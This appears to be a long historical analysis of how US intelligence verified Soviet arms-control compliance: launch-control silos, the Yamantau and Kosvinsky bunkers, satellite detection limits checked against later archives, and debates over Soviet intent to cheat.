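*SALT Intelligence* (Odeen, 1973), a memorandum to Kissinger dated 19 July, describes the questions the CIA was working on. The CIA was examining whether anyone could verify the Soviet explanation and what the Soviets could do to make the silos unusable for missiles. It was also examining whether the Soviets could give the silos a distinguishing feature that satellites would see early in the 18 to 24 months of construction. This last question mattered because the Soviets could have started many more silos by the time the first were finished.

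The silos' outward appearance was little help in telling whether they were built for missiles or for control crews. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) found it suspicious that they were cylindrical and had "blow away" doors and the type of suspension used in launch silos. But a control crew also has to survive a nuclear attack and send orders afterward, so Soviet engineers had good reason to protect the crew in much the same way as the missiles.

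Other evidence supported the Soviet account that the new silos were for launch control. The Soviets built them close to older control centers during 1973 and 1974, and the silos were few compared with the whole missile force. The tunnels and electronics also supported this account, and they made General Brown doubt that the silos were a disguise. Duckett told the National Security Council in March 1975 that the CIA had always believed the silos were for launch control.

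The location of the control silos was weaker evidence of their purpose than it might seem, because the Soviets could choose it. Colby said that the silos begun before the agreement had no old control centers nearby. He believed the Soviets might have placed the later ones closer to old centers to accommodate the Americans. A government trying to hide extra launchers could have done the same. The tunnels and equipment are more persuasive, since a missile silo would not need them on that scale.

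The investigation also led American analysts to conclude that their earlier estimate of 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers was probably slightly too high. The estimate included about 90 silos that were under construction when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement. Analysts had assumed that all of these were for missiles, but some were probably for control centers.

The Soviets could still convert the silos later. (The Heritage Foundation wrote that the Soviets were already building some 150 of them in 1973, apparently mistaking the American projection for a count.) The Americans proposed that the Soviets destroy the old control centers or put a different type of door on the new silos. By January 1976 the Soviets had not agreed to any visible change in the design, and analysts had found no feature that would clearly rule out conversion.

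The United States closed the question in early 1977, after more talks and a review of its intelligence. The State Department said the silos "were being used as launch-control facilities", but did not report finding a feature that made conversion impossible. Evidence of how the Soviets were using the silos seems to have settled the case, adding to what analysts already knew about the tunnels and equipment. The United States said it would keep watching for activity that might reopen the question.

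Even the Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles when they knew that the United States would detect a program of that size. It still objected that the State Department had not said what had become of the old control centers. If the Soviets had not dismantled them, they might not need all the new silos for launch control.

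## Yamantau, Kosvinsky and other deep underground sites

The control silos that worried US officials in 1973 were shallow enough for satellites to photograph the digging. From the late 1970s the Soviet Union built two complexes deep inside mountains in the Urals, Yamantau in the south and Kosvinsky in the north, where miners worked out of sight. SALT did not limit bunkers, so hiding what was in them did not break any agreement. The United States found both sites, but for years its officials could give only a rough size for Yamantau, and they never publicly established what it was for.

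### What stays visible above a tunnel

Miners start from a portal, an entrance in the hillside with level ground in front for trucks and machinery. A large complex needs several portals so people can still get out if one collapses. A crew can cover a portal with a shed, but the shed and its access road remain visible. On Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, builders had added a second tunnel entrance and four new buildings by June 2025. The entrance was close to a tunnel from 2004, according to Army Recognition's *Russia modernizes five key nuclear bases*.

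Tunnel crews usually dump the excavated rock near the portal, because hauling it far is expensive. The pale heap stands out against forest, and if it grows between two satellite photographs, the crews are probably still digging.

Steel and cement arrive by road or rail. Drills, pumps and fans need a power line. Air shafts open somewhere on the mountain, and in winter their warm, damp air can melt the snow. A project that lasts ten years or more also needs housing for the workers.

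An ordinary mine also has portals, spoil heaps, a railway and a town, so these features don't show that a site is military. But a mine ships out ore, and it often has a mill and ponds for the waste. An analyst can look for these to check a government's claim that a site is a mine.

### From a spoil heap to a length of tunnel

Suppose a photograph shows a spoil heap 300 meters long and 100 meters wide, and a stereo pair gives an average thickness of 10 meters. The heap's volume is 300,000 cubic meters. Broken rock has gaps between the pieces, so it takes up more room than it did in the mountain. If k is the ratio of loose volume to solid volume, then:

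V(tunnel) = V(heap) / k

A reasonable value of k for hard rock is 1.5, which gives 200,000 cubic meters of tunnel. A tunnel 8 meters wide and 5 meters high has a cross-section of 40 square meters, so the miners could have dug 5 kilometers of it.

This is a rough figure. If the thickness is off by up to 20 percent and k is between 1.3 and 1.7, the excavated volume is between about 140,000 and 280,000 cubic meters. The length is even less certain because the photograph doesn't show how wide the tunnels are. For cross-sections of 25 to 80 square meters, the heap could have come from just under 2 to about 11 kilometers of tunnel.

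The thickness of a spoil heap is especially hard to measure on a slope, where the analyst needs to know the shape of the ground underneath. Photographs from before the digging help. Builders can make a complex look smaller than it is by spreading spoil under roads, crushing it for concrete or taking it away by train. The complex can also look larger than it is if crews add rock and soil to the heap from leveling the ground for buildings.

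### Thirteen command posts and the bunkers of Moscow

Even with an accurate volume, an analyst can't tell what a bunker is for. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Soviet Civil Defense Alternate Headquarters/Command Facilities* (1979) identifies 13 reserve headquarters for Soviet civil defense, two near Moscow and eleven in other republics. Analysts learned what these sites were and roughly where they were from other intelligence, then studied the photographs for features that might help them find more. The sites were generally in the countryside on a main road, often near water, and 10 to 25 nautical miles (19 to 46 km) from a seat of government.

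The photographs supported some identifications better than others. Six of the eleven sites in the republics had a military civil defense unit nearby, and two others had an obstacle course for civil defense troops. The photographs of the remaining three showed no sign of civil defense. At a possible older site in Ukraine, dense foliage kept analysts from telling whether there was a bunker.

Solnechnogorsk, northwest of Moscow, had so much housing, along with an extra shelter for personnel, that analysts thought the national civil defense staff would probably move there in a crisis.

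The leadership had larger bunkers in Moscow. *The Mineshaft Gap*, by the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, lists one under the Kremlin and another at Ramenki, next to Moscow State University. A secret subway reportedly connects them and runs on to at least two more outside the city, near Voronovo and Sharapovo. According to a 1991 Pentagon publication that Lewis cites, the two bunkers under Moscow could hold 10,000 people. A city hides digging better than a forested mountain does, because the truckloads of excavated earth, the power lines and the air shafts could all belong to an ordinary subway line.

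### Yamantau

Soviet crews began work at Yamantau in 1978, according to Lewis, and the nearby closed town of Mezhgorye dates from 1979. Part of the complex reportedly lies under about 3,000 feet (900 m) of rock, according to TWZ's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*.

The site became a political issue in April 1996, when the *New York Times* reported that Russia was still building there. A Jamestown Foundation summary of the story mentions a railway, a highway and thousands of workers. American specialists could tell from such evidence that the project was very large, but their guesses about its purpose ranged from a nuclear command post to a secret production plant. The uncertainty mattered because Congress would approve aid for dismantling Russian nuclear weapons only if the White House certified that Russia was not undertaking military projects beyond its needs.

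A year later the *Washington Times* quoted unnamed defense officials who were skeptical of Russia's finances. The Jamestown Foundation noted that Russia was paying for bunkers while saying it lacked the money to destroy weapons on the START I schedule. The Pentagon's spokesman, Ken Bacon, was not worried. *Russians Still Digging Bunkers* (Kozaryn, 1997) quotes his argument that money for tunnels "is not being spent on developing new missiles". A congressional finding the same year accused Russia of deception and denial about Yamantau, although American officials had shown Russian diplomats around Cheyenne Mountain, the US command bunker in Colorado.

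In March 1998 General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces, could still estimate only that the complex had "millions of square feet" of underground space. He added, "We don't have a clue as to what they're doing there."

If the site has Habiger's three million square feet (280,000 square meters) of floor and 5-meter ceilings, its builders would have had to remove 1.4 million cubic meters of solid rock, which would make about 2.1 million cubic meters of rubble. Piled 10 meters deep, the rubble would cover 21 hectares, roughly 30 soccer fields, and would be hard to miss in satellite images.

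TWZ repeats a more dramatic claim, that Yamantau covers some 400 square miles (about 1,000 square kilometers), and compares it to the part of greater Washington that lies within the city's ring road. The tunnels can't have that much floor area, because with the same ceiling height, digging them would have produced almost 8 cubic kilometers of spoil. The figure might be the area of the restricted land around the mountain.

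Present and former Russian officials gave at least five explanations for the site: a mine, a store for national treasures, a food store, a dump for nuclear materials and a bunker for leaders in a nuclear war. In 1996 the Defense Ministry said it did not tell foreign media about construction that strengthened Russia's security, which made the mining explanation less believable.

A leadership shelter is the most likely of these explanations. It would explain the size and depth, and Bacon said publicly that the Russian bunkers were meant to protect leaders. A shelter for thousands of people would also need a great deal of food, so the food store explanation may have been partly true. There is little evidence for the stories about treasures and nuclear materials except the officials' word.

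The American guess about a secret plant was reasonable because the Soviet Union had already built three plutonium reactors underground near Krasnoyarsk. But those reactors drew their cooling water from the Yenisei, and Yamantau has no river of that size.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied Soviet nuclear command, wrote in 2003 that Yamantau was "more a shelter than a command post", because its communications were fragile and quartz in the mountain interfered with radio signals from inside.

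The quartz explanation is questionable, since dry quartz conducts electricity poorly and absorbs little radio energy. Depth may have mattered more. A low-frequency signal in rock falls to 37 percent of its original strength over a distance δ, in meters:

δ ≈ 503 √(ρ / f)

Here ρ is the rock's electrical resistivity in ohm-meters and f is the frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, with an assumed resistivity of 10,000 ohm-meters, δ is about 356 meters. About 8 percent of the signal's strength would remain after 900 meters of rock, and 43 percent after 300 meters, the thickness usually given for Kosvinsky. Engineers could run a cable to an antenna outside, but a nuclear attack might destroy it.

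It is unclear whether anyone still uses Yamantau. Reports in 1998 called it abandoned, and Lewis thinks it looks abandoned today. But Mezhgorye still had about 15,700 residents in 2021, which would be surprising if the complex were empty.

### Kosvinsky and the Perimeter system

Kosvinsky is about 600 kilometers north of Yamantau. Work there also began in the late 1970s and, by TWZ's account, ended in 1996. (American writers usually describe the mountain as granite, while geologists describe it as dunite and pyroxenite.)

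Kosvinsky's purpose was much less disputed than Yamantau's. By April 1997 the press was calling it a "nuclear-survivable, strategic command post". Blair wrote that American targeting officers regarded it as the "crown jewel" of Russia's wartime command system, because it could send very-low-frequency radio signals through the mountain to distant forces.

Missile crews would need such signals if an attack had destroyed Moscow. Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that from the early 1970s Soviet strategic forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so they had several communication channels and reserve command posts. Once the early-warning system detected an attack, leaders could issue a preliminary command that prepared the way for a later launch order.

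Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the best-known part of this arrangement. According to TWZ, duty officers in a deep bunker watched for three lights, which indicated that they had received authority in advance, that the Soviet leadership was out of action, and that a nuclear strike had been confirmed. If all three came on, the officers would launch rockets that would broadcast launch codes by radio to the surviving missile silos. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic system but rejected it.

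Kosvinsky's role in Perimeter is to transmit the launch order. InternetUA's *Глибоко під Уралом ховають "Мертву руку"* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Sunday Times* report, describes long-wave signals from the mountain to mobile launchers that carry the transmitter rockets. But Perimeter reportedly entered service in 1984, twelve years before builders finished Kosvinsky, so its first crews must have worked elsewhere or in a partly built complex.

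### The construction of 2018–2024

In September 2026 three news organizations published the most detailed account so far of either mountain. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian military procurement documents, which the Danish outlet's reporters collected from a public database in 2024. The documents include thousands of orders, starting in 2018, for Kosvinsky, which is officially named Object 1335. Some were for rock-drilling equipment and mine-style ventilation systems.

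By August 2024 the Defense Ministry had ordered at least 22,000 metric tons of steel, 56,500 tons of cement and about 600 kilometers of electrical cable, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system*. Satellite pictures showed extensive digging around the entrances and what appear to be six new entrances. Construction records list at least 24 underground spaces. The emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometers from the main entrance in a straight line, and a former soldier said people could cross the complex by bus.

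If a tunnel connects the exits, the distance between them gives a minimum size for the site. Digging a passage 2.5 kilometers long with a cross-section of 40 square meters would remove 100,000 cubic meters of solid rock, not counting any halls.

The cement is harder to interpret. Per Goltermann, a Danish engineering professor, estimated that it would make about 150,000 cubic meters of concrete. That would line roughly 6 kilometers of the same passage at a thickness of 1 meter, or about 12 kilometers at half a meter. But some of the concrete probably went into roads, surface buildings and blast walls, and some may have reinforced Soviet-era tunnels, so the orders don't show how much new tunnel there is.

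They do suggest a problem with judging the site by its spoil. That much concrete needs roughly 270,000 tons of sand and crushed stone, but the investigators documented orders for only 13,000. They may have missed some orders, or the builders may have used crushed rock from the tunnels. If all the missing stone came from inside the mountain, an estimate of the excavation based on the spoil heaps would be too low by close to 90,000 cubic meters of solid rock.

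The documents are most useful as evidence of the complex's purpose. According to one, it was to contain control, communications and security systems, with permanent quarters for people on combat duty. The ministry also bought refrigeration equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts, which would suit a bunker full of transmitters and computers. Satellite photographs might show the trucks that delivered this equipment, but could not show what it was for.

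An earlier leak of procurement documents, in 2025, did the same for Russian missile bases. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's underground nuclear missile sites mapped in leak* quotes Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists calling it "completely unprecedented" to be able to follow the plans inside the buildings and underground.

Kosvinsky is now much better understood than Yamantau, mainly because of this kind of evidence. Besides the procurement records, there are interviews with former soldiers, and the Dossier Center, one of the three organizations, published a photograph of a poster describing the site's history. The public evidence on Yamantau still consists mostly of satellite pictures, contradictory Russian statements and the opinions of American officials who said they did not know.

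Experts still disagree about what the work at Kosvinsky means. Danwatch writes that military analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant, and Lewis told its reporters that the Russians are "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". Podvig objects that Russia never deactivated the system. He accepts that the upgrade was significant but sees no sign that it changed how Russia would command its nuclear forces.

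Podvig's reading fits the evidence better. Blair already described Kosvinsky as a central part of the Russian command system in 2003, and orders for steel and cement don't show that a bunker was idle before the materials arrived. In November 2020 Vladimir Putin said that an "absolutely secure facility" for controlling nuclear forces was nearly complete. He did not say where it was, and the orders for Kosvinsky continued for almost four more years.

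## What satellites missed, judged by later evidence

Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist at the Rand Corporation, once said, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* opens a chapter on disputes over Soviet compliance with this remark. It would be true however much or little the Soviets had hidden. The American record of Soviet concealment includes only what someone noticed, such as the canvas at Plesetsk and the rubber submarine with a bend in it.

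### Why exposed concealments give no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of concealments found divided by the number attempted. If analysts found 20 Soviet concealments, the rate would be 80 percent if the Soviets had attempted 25, but 10 percent if they had attempted 200. The analysts could not tell from their files which rate was correct.

The files can also make the other side look worse at deception than it is. In a memo for the NRO from about 1970, Katz discussed a CIA report that called Soviet attempts to deceive photographic satellites "infrequent and for the most part poorly contrived". He agreed that the known attempts were poor, but thought the Soviets might want Americans to believe they were bad at deception. A badly camouflaged missile site could keep analysts busy while the real work went on elsewhere.

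Katz also argued that the Soviets had good reason to let the United States see their missiles. A weapon can't deter a country that doesn't know about it, and American statements about Soviet strength were more believable than Soviet ones. The satellites' past success was therefore a poor guide to how they would do against a government that no longer wanted its weapons to be seen.

His favorite example was a light factory, a plain rectangular building of a kind found all over the world. An analyst can't tell from above whether it makes batteries, radios or toys. The Soviets could run a real business around the edge of the building while digging a missile shaft in the middle at night, and then do the same in 499 other factories.

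Audiences objected that at least one of the 500 would come to light. If each site has a 1 percent chance of detection and the sites are independent, the chance that all of them escape is:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

That is less than 1 percent. Katz replied that the sites would not be independent. If analysts can't see through the concealment method at one factory, they may miss the other 499 for the same reason.

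He had also heard from a Soviet diplomat that in 1961 the Soviets found a cache of German bombs and shells at Kursk that had stayed hidden for at least 17 years. It was so big that removing it by train took months.

Katz's remedy was an experiment, which he proposed in 1961. One American team would build things secretly somewhere in a quarter of a million square miles of the United States, and another would look for them from the air. The organizers would know how many things the first team had hidden, so they could calculate a real detection rate. Nobody had run the experiment by the time of his memo. (When Katz asked audiences which team they would rather join, about 95 percent chose hiding.)

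The best substitute is evidence that didn't come from satellites. If an archive lists 50 weapons sites and satellites had found 45 of them, 90 percent is a fair estimate of the detection rate, as long as the archive doesn't leave out the best-hidden sites.

### ICBM launchers

The most useful archive for judging what satellites missed is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for defense industry from 1974 to 1990. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) compares them with American intelligence estimates.

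The papers list 1,398 Soviet ICBM silos in 1979. Soviet negotiators gave the same number of ICBM launchers in the data they supplied for SALT II that June, and the Americans, who had their own count, accepted it. (A yearly table in the papers gives 1,416 for 1979, but this includes 18 launchers for an orbital version of an older missile.)

START I provided another check. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the treaty added extensive on-site inspection to satellite monitoring. The Soviet Union again declared 1,398 ICBMs for September 1990, and Kataev gives the same total for that year, including 321 mobile missiles.

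Podvig concludes that US intelligence knew well how many missiles were in the Soviet ICBM force. His tables show no sign of a secret force like the one Katz imagined, and someone in Kataev's position would probably have known if there had been 500 extra missiles.

### The SS-20 count

The SS-20 was harder to monitor because its launchers were mobile. CIA's *The SS-20* counts 9 deployed missiles at the end of 1977 and 252 by mid-1981. According to a footnote, these figures leave out "refire missiles", the spares that crews could load after firing the first ones. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon's usual public figure was 441 launchers.

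In December 1987 the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the SS-20 and all other ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and exchanged lists of what they had. The Soviet list, in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), gives 48 SS-20 bases with a total of 405 launchers, so the American figure was about 9 percent too high.

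Most of the difference may come from nine bases in the western Soviet Union that had six launchers each instead of nine. If analysts assumed nine launchers at every base, they would have counted 432 at the 48 bases, and one more base would bring the total to 441.

The list also supports the analysts' method of counting garages. At every base, the number of fixed structures for launchers equals the number of launchers. In 1977, Perry thought satellites probably couldn't confirm a numerical limit on mobile ICBMs. Satellites came close to doing so for the SS-20, but only because the Soviets gave each launcher a garage with a sliding roof.

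### Missiles in storage

Satellite images of the garages did not show missiles kept elsewhere. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) reports that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991. About 250 of them, or 38 percent, had not been among the 405 deployed missiles.

Keeping so many in reserve was not in itself a sign of deception. The United States declared 689 missiles in the same range class, and 38 percent of those were not deployed either. But a missile in a warehouse is hard to see from orbit, and so is a crate of unaccounted-for AI chips.

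American agencies disagreed about the missile total. In January 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, an opponent of the INF treaty, said that secret data from the Pentagon's intelligence agency allowed for up to 300 missiles beyond the 650 that the Soviets had declared. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, responded by acknowledging that the agencies' estimates varied but said the Soviet data were "on the whole, within the bounds of our intelligence estimates".

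Those bounds were wide. An error of 300 would be 46 percent of the declared total, compared with 9 percent for the launchers. The estimates are still largely secret. The released text of CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a file prepared for a Senate hearing on the treaty, contains no production estimate, and censors withheld at least ten pages.

Inspectors could confirm that the Soviets destroyed 654 missiles, but not that these were all the missiles the Soviets had. Nitze told senators that no verification system could rule out a few hidden missiles in a country that large. He thought a secret force would lose military value over time because the Soviets couldn't flight-test it.

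Some missiles did escape the count. In March 1990 a new East German government chose to disclose that it had 24 SS-23s, a shorter-range type that the Soviet Union was destroying under the INF Treaty. The United States learned of the missiles from this disclosure. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have SS-23s too. The Soviets had handed them over before the treaty was signed and had not told American negotiators. Whether this broke the treaty was arguable, since the missiles belonged to other countries by then.

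### Nuclear warheads

Satellites can't see a warhead inside a missile or a bunker. Perry called their ability to detect a switch from single to multiple warheads "nonexistent".

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a decade before the first SALT agreements, American aircraft photographed a bunker near Bejucal, south of Havana, where Soviet troops were keeping nuclear warheads. According to Michael Dobbs's history *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), analysts dismissed the site partly because it had only one security fence, and they expected nuclear weapons to have more protection.

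Estimates of the whole Soviet stockpile were also far off. In September 1993 the *New York Times* reported that Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, had said the stockpile peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. This was about 12,000 more than the usual Western estimate, which had therefore missed more than a quarter of the warheads. American officials knew their figures were rough. In 1992 a senior CIA analyst told Congress that the former Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, give or take 5,000.

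Mikhailov's number is also uncertain. He published no records to support it, and later independent estimates put the peak nearer 40,000, which would still be well above what Western analysts had believed.

START I did little to settle the question. It calculated its warhead totals by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile, so they left out warheads in storage.

### The biological weapons program

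The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons and then expanded its program. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products.

American officials did suspect that the Soviets had a biological weapons program. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. The Americans suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed bad meat. In its 1985 compliance report, the White House accused the Soviets of keeping an offensive program but did not say how large it was.

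People who had worked in the program supplied the missing information. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the organization had about 30,000 employees at some 40 sites. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

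Alibek's figures are one man's account, and he had a book to sell. But Americans saw part of the program for themselves in 1995, when they visited a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, and found ten fermentation tanks of 20,000 liters each. A satellite photograph of the roof could not have shown the tanks. Even seeing them would not have proved what the plant was for, because drug companies use similar equipment.

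### Soviet missiles that the United States overrated

Podvig's comparison shows errors in the other direction. The table gives accuracy as the radius within which half the warheads land, and silo strength as the blast pressure a silo can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi).

| | US estimate | Kataev papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first ICBMs with separately aimed warheads | 470 m, later about 400 m | 650–700 m |
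| Accuracy of the improved versions | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Strength of the hardest silos | 5,000 psi, or even 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 psi |
| ICBM warheads in 1988 | about 10,000 (forecast of 1981–82) | about 6,500 |

The last figure in the table comes from multiplying Podvig's missile counts for 1988 by the number of warheads each type carried. The American forecast assumed that the Soviets would ignore the SALT II limits.

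The error in accuracy had the largest consequences. If R is the distance within which a warhead destroys a silo and C is the accuracy, the chance that one warhead destroys its target is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

A reasonable value of R for a half-megaton warhead against an American silo is 300 meters. With an accuracy of 250 meters, two warheads that both work would then have an 86 percent chance of destroying the silo. At 400 meters the chance falls to 54 percent, and an attack on all 1,000 Minuteman silos would leave about 460 missiles instead of 140.

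American estimates of this kind led to fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviets could destroy most American ICBMs, and added to the dispute over Soviet motives. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that US intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

This mistake did not require any Soviet deception. In October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of three missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for a new generation of missiles that they had expected in the early to mid-1980s, and assumed they were as accurate as that generation would be. The Soviets did not deploy missiles accurate to 220 meters until 1988.

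The archive's accuracy figures are for Soviet test flights of about 6,300 kilometers, but American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers away. Podvig did not have the details he needed to adjust the figures for the longer range.

### Exceptions to the pattern

American analysts generally counted large fixed launchers well but did much worse with stored missiles, warheads and work inside ordinary buildings. Even a large fixed structure could go undetected for years. The radar near Krasnoyarsk was as big as a large office block, and builders had been working on it for several years when analysts identified it in 1983. It stood deep in Siberia, where they were not expecting a radar of that kind. Soviet officials admitted in 1989 that it violated the ABM Treaty.

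The count of SS-20 launchers was close to the true number even though the launchers were mobile. Each launcher had a distinctive building, which seems to have mattered more to the count than whether the launcher could move. Analysts could also count silos from above, but a photograph of a silo's lid did not show how much pressure the silo could survive.

Analysts underestimated the Soviet warhead stockpile and overestimated Soviet missile accuracy, neither of which they could see. Adding a safety margin to every estimate, in case the Soviets were hiding something, would have made the overestimate of accuracy worse.

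The later evidence is also uneven. Most of it comes from governments that chose to disclose something, from officials with their own interests, or from one adviser's papers. Those papers can conflict with other accounts, for example over the SS-16, which Podvig's table lists as never deployed. If the Soviets hid something that no document, defector or inspector has revealed, it is missing from this comparison.

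## Whether Soviet secrecy meant an intent to cheat

American officials who agreed on what Soviet crews were covering could still disagree about why. Some thought the Soviet Union was hiding things so that it could break the arms agreements, in which case a net over a silo was a reason to distrust SALT II. Others thought its armed forces hid almost everything out of habit, with or without a treaty, which would make the net a nuisance for the SCC to deal with.

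### The case for intent

David Sullivan, a CIA analyst, was one of the most persistent accusers. He argued in the late 1970s that the United States had tolerated deception by Soviet negotiators and large-scale concealment of Soviet weapons. He resigned from the CIA in 1978 after admitting he had given a classified report to an aide to Senator Henry Jackson. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him in the first weeks of the Reagan administration and fired him in March 1981. An official recalled that Sullivan had wanted the administration to endorse "a laundry list of every Soviet misdeed since the birth of Lenin". He then advised three conservative senators, James McClure, Steven Symms and Jesse Helms.

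The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued in 1978 that infractions mattered mainly for what they revealed about Soviet attitudes. It thought small lapses in dismantling old launchers suggested that the Soviets would gradually exploit any relaxation in American surveillance. It also thought Soviet negotiators had deliberately left undefined the terms in the 1972 text that would have constrained missiles the Soviets were about to test.

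The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) said that the Soviets had used the agreements to legitimize a buildup they had already begun. It also said that the threat of an American withdrawal would probably not deter the Soviets from cheating, because a president who had worked hard for a treaty would be tempted to dismiss violations as minor.

The longest list of accusations came from the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens who advised the president. By Time's count, the committee found 17 "material breaches" of nine treaties and four other commitments, along with ten suspected violations. The committee wrote that Soviet noncompliance had "increased markedly since 1972" and complained that American protests had rarely stopped the conduct. It also complained that the Soviets had often refused steps that might have cleared up doubts,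 such as allowing inspections or ending encryption. It suggested that the Soviets might be testing what the United States could detect and how it would respond, or creating confusion to hide something more serious.

President Reagan kept the report for ten months before sending it to Congress in October 1984. In his covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984), he noted that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the report's methods or conclusions. A White House official told Time that endorsing it would have been "the kiss of death for arms control".

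The administration's own reports were more cautious. Time noted that the first, in January 1984, called the evidence inconclusive in three of its seven cases, and that outside experts disputed all seven. In a February 1985 message to Congress (Reagan Library), Reagan separated violations from probable violations, called the evidence on mobile missile-defense components ambiguous, and found that the Soviets had complied with two of the SALT I rules. But by March 1987 the White House was citing four reports that together gave "a clear picture of the continuing pattern" of Soviet conduct.

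Those four reports were not independent. Time described one of them, the advisory committee's, as relying heavily on data that Sullivan had gathered and interpreted. Sullivan was also advising the senators whose pressure had led to the January 1984 report. To some extent, then, the pattern was one analyst's reading of the evidence counted more than once.

The increase since 1972 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The February 1985 message accused the Soviets of violating, or probably violating, seven agreements. Of these, only the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons and the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty existed before 1972. More agreements gave the Soviets more opportunities to break one, so violations per agreement would have been a fairer measure.

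### The case for habit

Graybeal, the former American commissioner on the SCC, thought the Soviets valued secrecy for its own sake. He told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that American officials had learned at a 1958 conference on surprise attack that the Soviets treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving up any of it. If he was right, a crew could have put up a net out of habitual secrecy, even if it had no treaty violation to hide.

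Many people in Washington had expected satellites to change this. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* recalls a belief that satellites had made secrecy much less valuable to the Soviet military. If so, continued concealment would look suspicious. But secrecy still had some value. Satellites could count silos but could not show how accurate the missiles were, and Soviet officers could reasonably want to protect what remained hidden.

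Secrecy could also hide weakness. Everard describes how the Soviets managed their May Day parades in the 1950s so that US Air Force analysts greatly overestimated the number of Soviet bombers. As late as 1961 the Soviet Union had only about 190 long-range bombers. It had reason to keep foreigners from counting them even though no treaty limited their number.

The State Department's report of July 1979 found no violation of the SALT I agreements themselves. In several cases the Soviets had stopped doing what the Americans complained about. During 1973 and 1974, for example, they seemed to be using the radar of the SA-5 air defense system to track ballistic missiles in flight, which might have been a step toward a forbidden missile defense. The activity stopped soon after the United States raised the matter. This is hard to reconcile with the advisory committee's claim that protests rarely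 worked, though the committee may have been counting only cases it considered proven.

The State Department had its own reason to judge the Soviets generously, because the Carter administration was trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II. Graybeal had left the government by then, but he had spent years making the SCC work. He said he knew of no Soviet violation of the SALT I agreements. When senators asked about former defense secretary Melvin Laird, who had accused the Soviets in *Reader's Digest* of flagrant and contemptuous violations, Graybeal replied that Laird had "stretched the facts considerably". Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American SALT I delegation and later a historian of détente, also rejected the charge that the Soviets had violated the agreements.

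Graybeal did report one clear breach of the SCC's procedures. The Soviets had to dismantle an old launcher for each new submarine launcher above a limit of 740, and by early 1976 they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and agreed not to send any more of the new submarines on sea trials until they had caught up. The State Department reported that they met the new deadline of 1 June, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence findings, wrote that they did not finish until October.

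An earlier episode is harder to reconcile with a plan to cheat. In 1975 American analysts estimated that the Soviets had gone 6 launchers over the 740 mark. The Soviets reported that they were 23 over, and the CIA checked and confirmed this. The Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers to compensate. A government hiding launchers would have had little reason to report 17 that the Americans had missed, although the Americans would probably have found them eventually.

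The SS-19, the missile critics most often cited as a Soviet trick, was not a complete surprise either. During SALT I, a Soviet adviser told an American adviser informally that a larger missile was coming. Graybeal said the delegation therefore expected bigger missiles, and that nobody should have thought the limit on silo dimensions would prevent them.

### What cheating would have cost

Graybeal did not believe the Soviets would sign an agreement they planned to break, or one that forced them to cheat to get the weapons they wanted. But he expected them to push an agreement to its limits, because he thought only its letter mattered to them. Buchheim, his successor, saw the same attention to wording when the Soviets defended themselves over the SA-5 radar. They described their activity in terms that matched an American statement about permitted uses of radar, without mentioning the statement.

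Graybeal listed several costs of cheating. A secret program would probably take longer and cost more. The weapon might be less reliable, because engineers could not test it in the best way. The risk of getting caught was "always greater than zero", and exposure would have political consequences. One way to write this is that cheating pays only if:

(1 − p) × G > K + p × L

Here G is the military gain, K is the extra burden of working in secret, p is the chance of detection, and L is the political loss if the other side finds out. Suppose G is 10 units, K is 2 and L is 20. Cheating is then worthwhile only if p is below about 27 percent.

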